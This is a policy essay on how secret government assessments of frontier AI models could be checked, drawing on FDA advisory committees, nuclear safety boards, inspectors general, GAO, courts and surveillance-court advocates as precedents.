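Legal rights also depend on someone to enforce them. In 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal whistleblowers. The board that hears their appeals lacked enough members to decide cases for much of that year. An employee who waited months for a ruling might lose her income in the meantime, even if she eventually won.

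Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act covers most workers, including AISI's, but doesn't protect a disclosure that breaks the Official Secrets Act. The European Union's staff rules protect officials who report serious wrongdoing through approved channels. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered people who report that a company has broken the AI Act.

In the United States, California has gone furthest in protecting whistleblowers inside AI companies. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the law doesn't seem to cover outside testers such as METR.

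## What does review by an outside board add?

Testers are less likely to need whistleblower protection if a standing review board outside their agency already examines their work. The members of such a board are experts, often part-time, who meet regularly to question the agency's technical judgements, so nobody has to arrange a review in the middle of a dispute.

The United States has used such boards for decades in medicine and nuclear power, and has given them very different rights.

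| | FDA drug advisory committees | Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | The agency | The agency | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Who decides when it gives an opinion? | Mostly the agency | Congress, for new reactors; otherwise mostly the agency | The board |
| What does it see? | Papers from the agency and the company | The application and the agency's review | Sites, staff and records, including secret ones |
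| Can the public read its opinion? | Yes | Yes, except classified parts | Yes, except classified parts |
| Must the decision-maker answer? | No | Not on a licence, though staff usually do | Yes, in writing |

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, can ask a committee of outside doctors, statisticians and patient representatives to vote on a drug. The FDA writes the questions and doesn't have to follow the vote.

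*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared committee votes at 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA did next. The agency departed from the advice 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than the committee, for instance by rejecting a drug the committee had supported.

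The FDA can look much more cautious than its advisers because committees vote yes far more often than no, which gives the agency more favourable votes to depart from. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that the FDA was more restrictive than the committee after 23% of favourable votes and less restrictive after 19% of unfavourable ones, which is nearly even. The agency disagreed more often when the committee was split.

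Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 advisory committee meetings held from 2010 to 2021 and tracked the FDA's decisions through November 2022. By then, the agency's actions matched 88% of the votes. It had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that committees supported, but also 20 of the 60 they opposed. Among drugs that won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote. A no vote may lead companies to gather better evidence, although weak applications would probably have taken longer anyway.

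New evidence may well have justified many of the late approvals, but the FDA rarely asked its advisers to review it. Advisers voted again on a question that a committee had already answered at only eight meetings. At six of those, the vote changed from no to yes.

An agency is sometimes right to overrule its outside advisers. In 2019 the FDA's advisory committee on cancer drugs voted 8–5 to delay the drug selinexor until a larger trial had finished. The FDA approved it anyway, and the trial later supported the drug.

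High agreement between the FDA and its advisers is also weak evidence that the advisers influence its decisions. As Daval and colleagues point out, the advisers may have predicted what the FDA already meant to do, or the agency may have organised meetings to favour the answer it wanted. The FDA has also been consulting its advisers less often, with 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* reports that researchers questioned whether the FDA has stable criteria for choosing which drugs to refer. An AI agency that was equally free to choose which cases to refer could avoid overruling its board by not sending it the hardest ones.

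### Aducanumab

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, because an early analysis suggested they would fail. When it analysed the fuller data, patients on the high dose in one trial seemed to have declined a little more slowly, but patients in the other trial had not. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

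The FDA approved aducanumab the following June by a different route, accelerated approval. This lets the agency rely on an early sign that a drug is reasonably likely to help, provided the company later confirms the benefit. The sign was a reduction in amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The committee had not voted on whether that reduction made a benefit reasonably likely, and FDA staff had told it at the meeting that they weren't using amyloid as evidence the drug worked.

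Three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. His involvement may have biased the study's criticism of the FDA, but anyone can check its counts against public records.

Two House committees reported in December 2022 that the FDA's approval process for aducanumab was "rife with irregularities". FDA and Biogen staff had held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges in one year, and had written the advisory committee's main briefing document together. Its main text was far more favourable than the attached review by an FDA statistician, who thought the evidence inadequate. The health department's inspector general later examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, including aducanumab's.

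The committee did not stop the approval, but it gave doctors and insurers a public analysis to compare with the FDA's. Some large hospitals refused to offer the drug. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage mainly to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* attributes part of the outrage over the approval to the FDA going against its advisers, which was already uncommon. If the committee had met in secret, few doctors or insurers would have known about the disagreement.

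An AI agency could sidestep its board in the same way. It might ask the board whether a model crosses the threshold and, if it dislikes the answer, clear the model because its safeguards look strong. To prevent this, the board would need to see the actual grounds for a clearance decision before anyone announces it. It would need the raw logs as well as the team's summary.

### The committee that reviews nuclear reactors

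The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has less choice about consulting its advisers. By law, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards must review every application to build or operate a nuclear power plant. Its report goes into the public record, apart from anything classified.

Congress imposed these duties because the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had kept a safety warning from the public. In 1956 the committee, which then had no legal standing, told the agency that nobody yet knew enough to be sure that Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit, would be safe. The agency allowed construction to start anyway. The next year Congress made the committee permanent and required it to publish its reports. Part of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

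The committee has also prompted design changes. In 2020 it was reviewing NuScale's small reactor, which uses boron in its cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. Members noticed that after some emergency shutdowns, water with too little boron could collect outside the core and might restart the reaction if it flowed in. NuScale changed the design so that the boron would mix better. The committee still worried that operators could push the water into the core by mistake while recovering from an accident, but it supported approving the design overall.

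The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards finds such problems partly because it reviews applications differently from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff. At a public meeting in June 2026, committee members explained that the staff check an application chapter by chapter against the rules (*Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2026). The committee asks how the whole plant would control heat and hold in radioactive material, then closely examines whatever is new. An AI board could start from the argument for clearing a model and test its weakest step, such as the assumption that attackers have no better tools than the testers did.

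The NRC doesn't always take the committee's advice. Dave Petti, the committee's vice chairman, described a company that wanted to relax accepted design standards for a type of reactor with no operating history. The committee thought this might be reasonable for a later plant but not for the first one, and the NRC's staff disagreed. Greg Halnon, the chairman, added that some companies seemed to be "force fitting" the standards to match designs they had already drawn up. It is the same mistake to choose a threshold for an AI after seeing its results.

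### The limits since 2025

In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, required the NRC to cut the committee to "the minimum necessary" under the law and have it concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. In November 2026, the NRC issued a rule to carry this out. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December.

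According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the NRC will no longer have to send plants' licence renewal applications to the ACRS. The committee will also lose its regular review of the NRC's safety research, and its right to propose a new rule and get a response within 90 days. It can have as few as seven members, compared with nine over the past year and a legal maximum of 15.

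Supporters of the limits consider much of the committee's old work redundant. *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from Rep. Harshbarger's office, promotes a bill to write the limits into law. It argues that the committee was essential in 1957, when the government had few nuclear experts, but that the NRC has since acquired plenty of its own. The NRC's loss of experienced staff weakens this argument. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

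The NRC expects the rule to save about $16 million in total, or less than $400,000 a year after discounting. That is small compared with the cost of one reactor, so speed is the better argument for the rule. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), Newsroom America's reprint of the agency's announcement, quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh as saying the change "focuses that expertise where it matters most".

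Halnon has also endorsed the rule, and he told the June meeting that the committee had begun trimming its reviews before the order. But the Commission appoints the committee's members and even had to approve their request to advertise for a new colleague, as Safford (2026) records in *Staff Requirements*. Halnon described the committee as independent but constrained by the Commission's expectations and the president's order. An outsider can't easily tell how freely he supports the rule. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the NRC was asked what part Halnon's committee and other independent bodies had played in its 27 current rule changes, and was asked for every formal objection its staff had filed.

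The provisions Congress had written into the statute survived because an executive order can't repeal them, but the duties that rested on the NRC's own rules did not. If an AI board existed only by executive order, a president could abolish it by signing another one.

### A board that reviews secret work and must get an answer

The **Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board** is a closer model for classified AI tests than the bodies that oversee medicines or civilian reactors, because those fields don't involve much military secrecy. Congress created the board in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The department had been running these sites largely without outside checks, and several had serious safety and contamination problems. The board has up to five members, with no more than three from the same party. Its staff have security clearances, and it keeps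 inspectors at the main sites.

The board can send the Energy Secretary formal recommendations, but it can't fine anyone or close a building. The Secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject a recommendation in writing. If the Secretary rejects it and the board repeats it, the Secretary has to decide again and inform Congress. The board publishes its recommendations and the replies, except for classified material. When it sees an imminent or severe danger, it can also raise it with the president.

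In 2009 the board warned that an earthquake followed by a fire at the plutonium plant in Los Alamos, New Mexico, could expose people nearby to far more radiation than the department's guideline allowed. The department accepted the recommendation, removed material that could burn and strengthened parts of the building. The board's concerns about the plant continued for years, so the duty to reply led the department to act but not to fix the problem quickly or completely.

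In 2018 the department also issued an order limiting which sites and documents the board could see. The board objected, and Congress responded by spelling out the board's right of access in law. Vacancies are harder to protect against, because a president who dislikes such a board can weaken it by not nominating members. In 2025 unfilled seats left the board without a quorum, which restricted what it could do.

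### Handing the classified test to a research centre

No outside body checks the classified AI benchmark under Executive Order 14409. Soon after Trump signed the order, Hickok (2026) complained in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that it gave no role even to Congress's auditors. In October, Mingyan Liu proposed bringing in federally funded research and development centres in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo. These centres are non-profit bodies that work for government under agreements limiting their outside work. Liu suggested four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by MITRE, because they already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

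The full text, which the federation also included in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), sets out five steps:

1. The departments named in the order write the classified benchmark, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Pentagon assigns it to a research centre.
3. The centre runs the tests on isolated computers and keeps the full logs and code versions.
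4. It reports that the model "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or is "undetermined" on each standard, and explains its methods and the model's limitations.
5. The NSA director uses the report to decide whether the model is covered.

Liu mainly worries that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. The order is less clear about these two roles than the memo suggests, but the plan would be useful either way. It would take measurement away from the office that makes the decision, and the "undetermined" option would discourage testers from forcing a doubtful result into a yes or no.

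The research centres' independence from developers is fairly convincing, because AI companies couldn't buy their services or threaten their income. Liu compares the plan with FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors report and officials decide. Cloud companies generally hire and pay those assessors themselves, so the research centres would be more independent.

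The four centres may be less independent of the Pentagon. It pays for all of them, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, sponsors one, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A centre that embarrassed its sponsor might worry about its next contract, much as CAISI might worry about getting its next model to test. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, another proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, praises this closeness and describes the centres' long partnerships with a sponsor as ensuring "alignment with government priorities".

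Liu admits that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them much better than the present arrangement. That is probably right for measurement errors, since an engineer at Lincoln Laboratory has little to gain from misreporting how often a model broke into a test network. But the centres would take the threshold as given, so they couldn't correct one that was too generous. Someone would also need to review the centres' tests, since an assessment done outside the agency can still be wrong.

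Agencies would need extra time to coordinate under the plan. Liu calls this manageable but doesn't say how many days it would take, although the government gets the model for only 30. The memo's rough budget is $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, for perhaps 15 to 30 evaluations. After the first year, each evaluation would cost about $700,000 to $3.3 million. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years annually, less than 1% of what Congress lets the Pentagon buy from such centres.

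The memo rejects CAISI for this job because it has too little money and isn't a national security body. The first reason is circular, since even the low estimate for the centre's first year is about three times CAISI's usual allocation and would pay for many more testers there. The second reason is stronger for a classified cyber test. But someone from CAISI could still review the centre's report without running the tests, which would add a reviewer the Pentagon doesn't pay.

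### Rival designs

The National AI Laboratory would be a new research centre sponsored by the Commerce Department, so it would not depend on the Pentagon. But under the proposal it would also support export promotion, giving it the same dual mission that makes people doubt CAISI.

Others favour an **accident-investigation board** like the National Transportation Safety Board, which studies plane crashes, publishes the causes and makes recommendations that the Transportation Secretary must answer within 90 days. Such a board could use evidence from real harm to investigate why testers had missed a danger. The government created a similar board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. It published a severe report on Microsoft's security failures in 2024. The Homeland Security Department dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese break-ins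 at American telephone companies. The transportation board has a firmer basis in law, but any accident board can start investigating only after an accident has happened.

A third group wants accredited private verifiers. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and an early version offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Verifiers could grow faster than a government team and compete on skill but, like other private auditors, they would want their clients to hire them again.

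### Advice, a duty to reply, or a veto

| What the board can do | If the decision-maker disagrees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Nothing further has to happen | Officials can ignore it quietly if the advice is secret |
| Require a reply | The official must give written reasons by a deadline | Vague reasons may satisfy the rule |
| Veto | The system waits until the board agrees or someone senior overrules it | The board takes over the decision, including the risk of false alarms |

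Advice works best when many people can read it, as they could with the advice on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. An AI board whose advice is classified would lose most of that benefit, so it would need another way to make officials take its advice seriously.

A veto would strengthen an outside board's review, but in Britain and the United States the assessment teams can't block a commercial model themselves, and a board that reviews their work could hardly have more power than they do. Governments could give a board a veto over their own use of AI, such as software that helps to choose targets. The investigators of the Columbia disaster recommended something similar for NASA, a separate technical authority. But a board with a veto over military software would have to judge military need as well as test results, and its members may know little about military need.

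A duty to reply works better in most cases. It leaves the decision with someone the public can hold responsible, and it creates a document that an inspector or a later board can read. The Energy Secretary gets 45 days to reply, which is longer than the whole AI review would take, so the deadline would have to be a few days. To discourage vague answers, the board could state exactly which claim it disputes and what evidence would change its mind, and the official would have to respond to that claim.

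### Would a board cause too much delay, or too many leaks?

Reviews cause the most delay when they come last. NRC commissioner Douglas Weaver recalled at the June meeting that people used to see the reactor committee as a gauntlet, because its review came at the end and lengthened the process. The committee now starts as soon as the NRC accepts an application. It needed only one or two meetings for a recent reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, where most of the technology was familiar.

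An AI board could read the test plan on the first day, when a missing test is still easy to add, and concentrate on what has changed since the last model. One member could screen routine cases, as the reactor committee's specialists do. The board would have to control that screening, or the agency could classify every awkward question as routine. Some shortcuts also leave the public with less to read. For example, the reactor committee now saves time by settling some questions in a phone call when it would once have held a subcommittee meeting.

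Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, but five cleared members reading logs in a secure room would add little risk to a process that already involves several departments and a developer. The defence nuclear board has handled weapons secrets for more than three decades. Secrecy can, however, damage the review. Petti said one letter was among the hardest the committee had ever written, because the company had declared everything confidential. Members had to look at the material on a screen and then couldn't discuss it in their open meeting. An AI board would need closed sessions for attack methods and a rule requiring developers to justify each claim of secrecy.

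### Are there enough experts?

A board that required recent experience in a frontier laboratory would soon face the same conflicts of interest as the assessment teams. Even the reactor committee, which draws on a much older profession, may require a new member to sell shares or give up contracts and grants, according to PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust* (2026).

An outside board of seven would need only one or two members who have trained a frontier model and could judge how well the team elicited the model's abilities. A statistician can tell whether ten test runs support the conclusion, and a network defender can say whether a simulated company resembles a real one. Because these specialists trained in other fields, they are also less likely to share the team's blind spots. Britain and the United States could also lend each other reviewers with security clearance.

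### Who checks the board?

If an assessment team needs an outside board because experts make mistakes, then the board needs a checker for the same reason, and so does that checker, without end.

An outside board can be worth having even if it misses some faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team misses 10 of every 100 serious faults, and that each board added catches half of those that remain. The first board would catch five faults and the second two or three. The fifth would catch only about one in every 320 serious faults, for roughly the same cost and delay as the first. A government can sensibly stop after one or two boards. If the boards tend to miss the same faults, it should stop even sooner and look for a different kind of reviewer.

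Extra layers of review can also make people careless. A tester who knows that two boards will read her report may check it less thoroughly, and a board may assume that the testers have already dealt with the obvious faults. Making a named person responsible for each part of the work would help, because each person would then know which mistakes they were expected to find.

A board and the team it reviews can check each other, so each checker doesn't need another above it. NRC staff answer the reactor committee's letters, and each side finds errors in the other's work. An AI team could likewise publish or file a rebuttal if it thought its board had misread the evidence. At some point a non-expert, such as a minister or a member of Congress, has to judge the exchange. They can't repeat a cyber test, but they can usually tell whether an agency answered the board's objection or avoided it.

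## Can legislatures, inspectors and courts check an assessment that is secret?

Members of Congress can't judge whether an agency has answered an objection unless they can read both the objection and the answer. For the American cyber tests, they may have trouble even finding out the rules. The threshold that makes a model "covered" is classified. The voluntary framework for how developers submit models for review is apparently unclassified, but the White House finished it at the start of August 2026 and chose not to publish it. A White House official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), which opened the non-profit Protect Democracy's lawsuit to obtain the framework, quotes the remark.

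Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' September article *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because the company's head, Sam Altman, mentioned it. He called the process "productive", but nobody outside it can check that description.

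Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer may have to guess at terms that its biggest rivals have read.

### What Congress can find out

Members of Congress are entitled to receive secrets by virtue of their office, but their staff need security clearances, and agencies have considerable control over which committees see what. The intelligence and armed services committees oversee the NSA, while the science and commerce committees oversee CAISI. Lawmakers who understand CAISI's tests may therefore never see the NSA's benchmark, and those who see it may have no adviser who can tell good elicitation from bad.

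The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities. The NSA could argue that testing an American company's product isn't an intelligence activity, but Congress could explicitly require briefings on the benchmark, as it did for the Pentagon's cross-functional team.

So far lawmakers have mostly written letters. The Associated Press (AP) reported that Congress asked in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. Ro Khanna's letter to the Commerce Department was one such request. AP's November story mentioned no answer, and the White House didn't respond to AP's specific questions about CAISI.

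Five Democratic senators wrote a different letter on 3 August, about the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They argued that customers who fear losing access to American models without warning may switch to Chinese ones. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This format is sensible because it makes officials decide which parts of the answer have to be secret. But Democrats were still asking about the framework two months later, when two senators wrote a letter about the industry's influence on it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

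Officials can ignore such letters because members of the minority party usually can't issue subpoenas. Democrats will gain that power on 3 January 2027, when they take control of both chambers and their committees. Mark Warner, who signed the August letter, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, so he is in line to lead it. A committee could question the NSA's director in a closed session and demand the record of how the threshold was set.

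A subpoena can still take years to enforce, long enough for developers to release and replace dozens of AI models. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, to testify. He did so in June 2021, after a court fight and a change of president.

Congress can apply pressure faster by withholding money. In the 2026 defence act, it held back a quarter of the Defense Secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon supplied material that included unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. It could hold back part of the benchmark's funding until it receives a briefing, though the president would have to sign the bill.

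Congress can also seek information when a law is due to expire. Companies that report software flaws through the Gold Eagle programme rely on a 2015 law to protect them from lawsuits, and Congress has been renewing that law for short periods. A senior official admitted that without renewal the programme would be "fundamentally challenged", according to Protect Democracy. Lawmakers could ask to see Gold Eagle's terms before they vote to renew. A threat to let the protections lapse would be only partly believable, because a lapse would also make it harder to fix dangerous flaws.

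Even a fully informed lawmaker may be unable to tell the public what is wrong. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government interpreted the Patriot Act, but the interpretation was secret, so he couldn't explain what he meant. Two years later the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk.

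### Inspectors general

Most large federal agencies have an inspector general, who investigates waste, misconduct and mismanagement within the agency. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine both CAISI and the bureau that restricted Anthropic's models. The NSA and the Pentagon have their own inspectors general.

An inspector general has a legal right to an agency's records and can subpoena documents from private companies. The agency's head supervises the inspector general but normally can't stop an inquiry. The inspector reports to the head and to Congress. If the inspector reports a particularly serious problem, the head must pass that report to Congress within seven days. Secret programmes get less scrutiny, because the Defense Secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing certain inquiries to protect national security. The inspector then informs Congress,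 and the Secretary has to give reasons.

Few inspectors general employ people who could judge a cyber test of a frontier model. Inspectors general are much better placed to find out whether a superior changed the test's conclusion, because the evidence would be in drafts, emails and interviews. An investigator who doesn't understand elicitation could still notice, for example, that "dangerous" was changed to "moderate" the afternoon before a report went to the White House.

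But inspectors general may be unable to trace a decision to its source, because the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, doesn't have one. The Commerce Department's inspector general could read the instruction to stop publishing if it arrived in writing, but couldn't investigate the office that sent it. If CAISI's senior staff work from the White House, more of the important conversations will happen where no inspector general has authority.

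Inspectors general also have little job security. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch, who had earlier held the same post at the NSA. The law required Trump to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law. She declined to reinstate them because he could give notice and dismiss them again.

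Her ruling leaves the notice requirement with some value, since Congress would have a month to ask why an inspector general was being removed during an inquiry. But the notice wouldn't save the inspector's job, and an inspector general considering whether to investigate the benchmark will know that.

### The Government Accountability Office

Congress's own auditors are harder to remove. The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early.

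GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 government-wide requirements on AI in federal laws, orders and guidance as of July 2025, and listed ten executive branch groups that oversee or advise on AI. Not all of this is supervision. The requirements include publishing a strategy and listing the agency's uses of AI, and several of the groups mainly coordinate research or advise the president. GAO described these arrangements but didn't test whether they work. The count predates Executive Order 14409 by almost a year.

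GAO had some trouble getting even this information. Officials at the White House budget office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy declined to meet the auditors, although the science office sent written comments. Michael Kratsios, who heads that office, might be no more willing to meet them about the classified benchmark.

Agencies can also ignore GAO's advice. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, mostly about keeping track of the AI they use. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of them.

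It is unclear whether GAO has begun to examine CAISI's tests or the NSA's benchmark. The closest precedent is GAO's audit of the Pentagon's operational test office. GAO could likewise check whether an AI testing team has enough specialists, follows its own procedures and keeps usable records. It could start from its 2021 framework, which gives auditors questions to ask about how an AI system is governed, tested and monitored.

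GAO has auditors with high security clearances and can normally sue an agency that withholds records. But it can't sue over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence, and the NSA might try to bring the benchmark under that heading. Congress has also neglected the access that GAO does have. In 2008 the Comptroller General, David Walker, told a Senate hearing that GAO still had office space at the NSA but didn't use it, because no committee was asking for work there.

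### Why courts have little to review

A federal judge can read classified evidence, and courts regularly overturn agency decisions that have no reasonable basis. But a court can use that power only if someone brings a case about a decision with legal consequences. Under the Supreme Court's usual test, from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished deciding, and its action must determine someone's rights or obligations.

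Most AI assessments would fail this test. Transformer notes that nobody is legally obliged to act on CAISI's findings, so a court would probably find nothing to cancel. The voluntary framework has the same weakness, and Executive Order 14409, like most executive orders, creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

Protect Democracy alleges that on 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under an export power that it had never used to control access to an AI model. According to the Brennan Center, officials apparently acted on a tip from another company about a loophole in the models' safeguards, before the classified testing process could have started. Such a directive plainly affects a company's rights, but the export-control law exempts it from ordinary judicial review, so a company can only argue that the government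 violated the Constitution or went beyond its powers altogether. The department lifted the restrictions after 18 days, which removed most of the reason to sue.

Anthropic did go to court in 2026 over a different measure, the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably punishment for the company's public criticism. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under another law while it considered the case. These early rulings concerned who may sell to the government, not whether a model was safe, but they show how fast a court can act when a company has a concrete measure to challenge.

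People harmed by an AI that officials wrongly cleared would have a much weaker case than a company harmed by a false alarm. In 1973 a fire in the lavatory area of a Boeing 707 killed more than 120 people near Paris. The airline and victims' families argued that American officials had been negligent in certifying the aircraft. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that they couldn't sue, because Congress had protected the officials' judgement about how thoroughly to inspect. A court would probably also protect an AI tester's decision to stop after ten runs. Because companies are the ones who can sue, lawsuits may push officials towards leniency.

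### Suing for the rules

Protect Democracy tried a narrower approach under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records and sue if an agency withholds them. On 7 August it asked four agencies for the framework's text, its participants and legal basis, and the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access. It did not ask for the benchmark or the threshold, so the agencies couldn't simply answer that the material was classified. The National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued on 1 September. Josh Becker, a California state senator, filed a declaration supporting the group, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

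The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement later that month, but that the cyber director's office then declined to produce key documents. Protect Democracy can ask the judge to read the documents privately and decide whether an exemption covers them. The group could still lose, because there are exemptions for internal deliberations and trade secrets as well as classified records. If it wins, the public will learn how the process is supposed to work, but not how any model performed.

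Judges also tend to accept the government's word about what is dangerous to reveal, but one case suggests they should read the documents themselves. After a B-29 bomber crashed in 1948 while testing secret equipment, the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, citing national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment. A later court found that the Air Force might sincerely have worried about revealing how the aircraft worked. Even so, the secrecy had hidden a safety failure from the widows, who were best placed to complain about it.

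### An opponent with a security clearance

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, has faced a similar problem for longer. It normally hears only from the government, because telling a suspected spy about the hearing would defeat the purpose of the surveillance. The court repeatedly approved the bulk collection of phone records with nobody there to argue against it.

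After Snowden's leaks, Congress told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 2015 to keep a list of at least five outside advocates eligible for security clearances. The judges must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless they find that inappropriate. In 2018, with the advocates' help, the court found that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages didn't require agents to properly record why they were searching for information about Americans. An appeals court largely agreed the next year, and the FBI changed its rules.

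The advocates take no part in cases that look routine. None took part when the court approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. An advocate who saw only the applications might have missed them too, since investigators found many of them by comparing the applications with the FBI's own files.

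An AI advocate would therefore need the full test logs, and someone other than the assessment team should choose which cases the advocate gets. Random selection would catch some faults that nobody expected. The advocate could argue that the team had missed a danger or exaggerated one. The surveillance court also has an independent judge to hear the argument, which the AI process lacks. Under Executive Order 14409, the advocate would have to persuade the NSA's director, so a duty to reply in writing would matter more.

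### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board shows how much an outside body can say publicly about a secret programme. Its five members, no more than three from one party, can see classified material on counterterrorism. In January 2014 the board published a long report on the bulk collection of phone records. The board concluded that the programme had no adequate legal basis, and said it knew of no case where the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year.

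The board could do this partly because Snowden had already revealed the programme, and officials then declassified more details about it. Its later report on another surveillance programme was mostly favourable, which made it harder to dismiss the board as hostile to intelligence work.

In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, including Edward Felten, a computer scientist of the kind an AI board would want. That left one member and no quorum, so the board couldn't formally begin new reviews or issue reports in its own name, although the staff continued some work. A judge ruled in May that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold that summer.

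Even with every seat filled, the board would have no clear right to examine the AI benchmark, since its mandate concerns terrorism. Congress could extend the mandate or create a similar board for AI. In either case, it should let the remaining members keep issuing reports when seats are empty, so that a president can't silence the board by dismissing members.

### How much really has to be secret?

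The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to be secret, TechRadar reports, and for some parts this is clearly right. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train its model to score slightly below it. A foreign government could learn which attacks American officials fear and which they consider harmless. Models under test may also find real flaws in widely used software, which criminals could exploit if they learned of them before they were fixed. Companies might stop volunteering unreleased models if the government published the models' weaknesses or moved the companies' share prices.

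Semafor's opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the framework is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new methods of attack and defence. If that is its purpose, the public loses less when the results stay secret. But then officials and companies shouldn't cite a completed review as evidence that a model is safe.

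None of these arguments justifies hiding the basic rules. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, proposes publishing the definitions and general criteria and withholding only details that would help an attacker. The government has done almost exactly this before with software flaws. When agencies discover one, they have to decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep it for spying. In 2017 the White House published the procedure for deciding, including which agencies take part and what they must consider, while keeping the flaws themselves secret. The NSA runs the secretariat for that process, so it is used to working under public rules.

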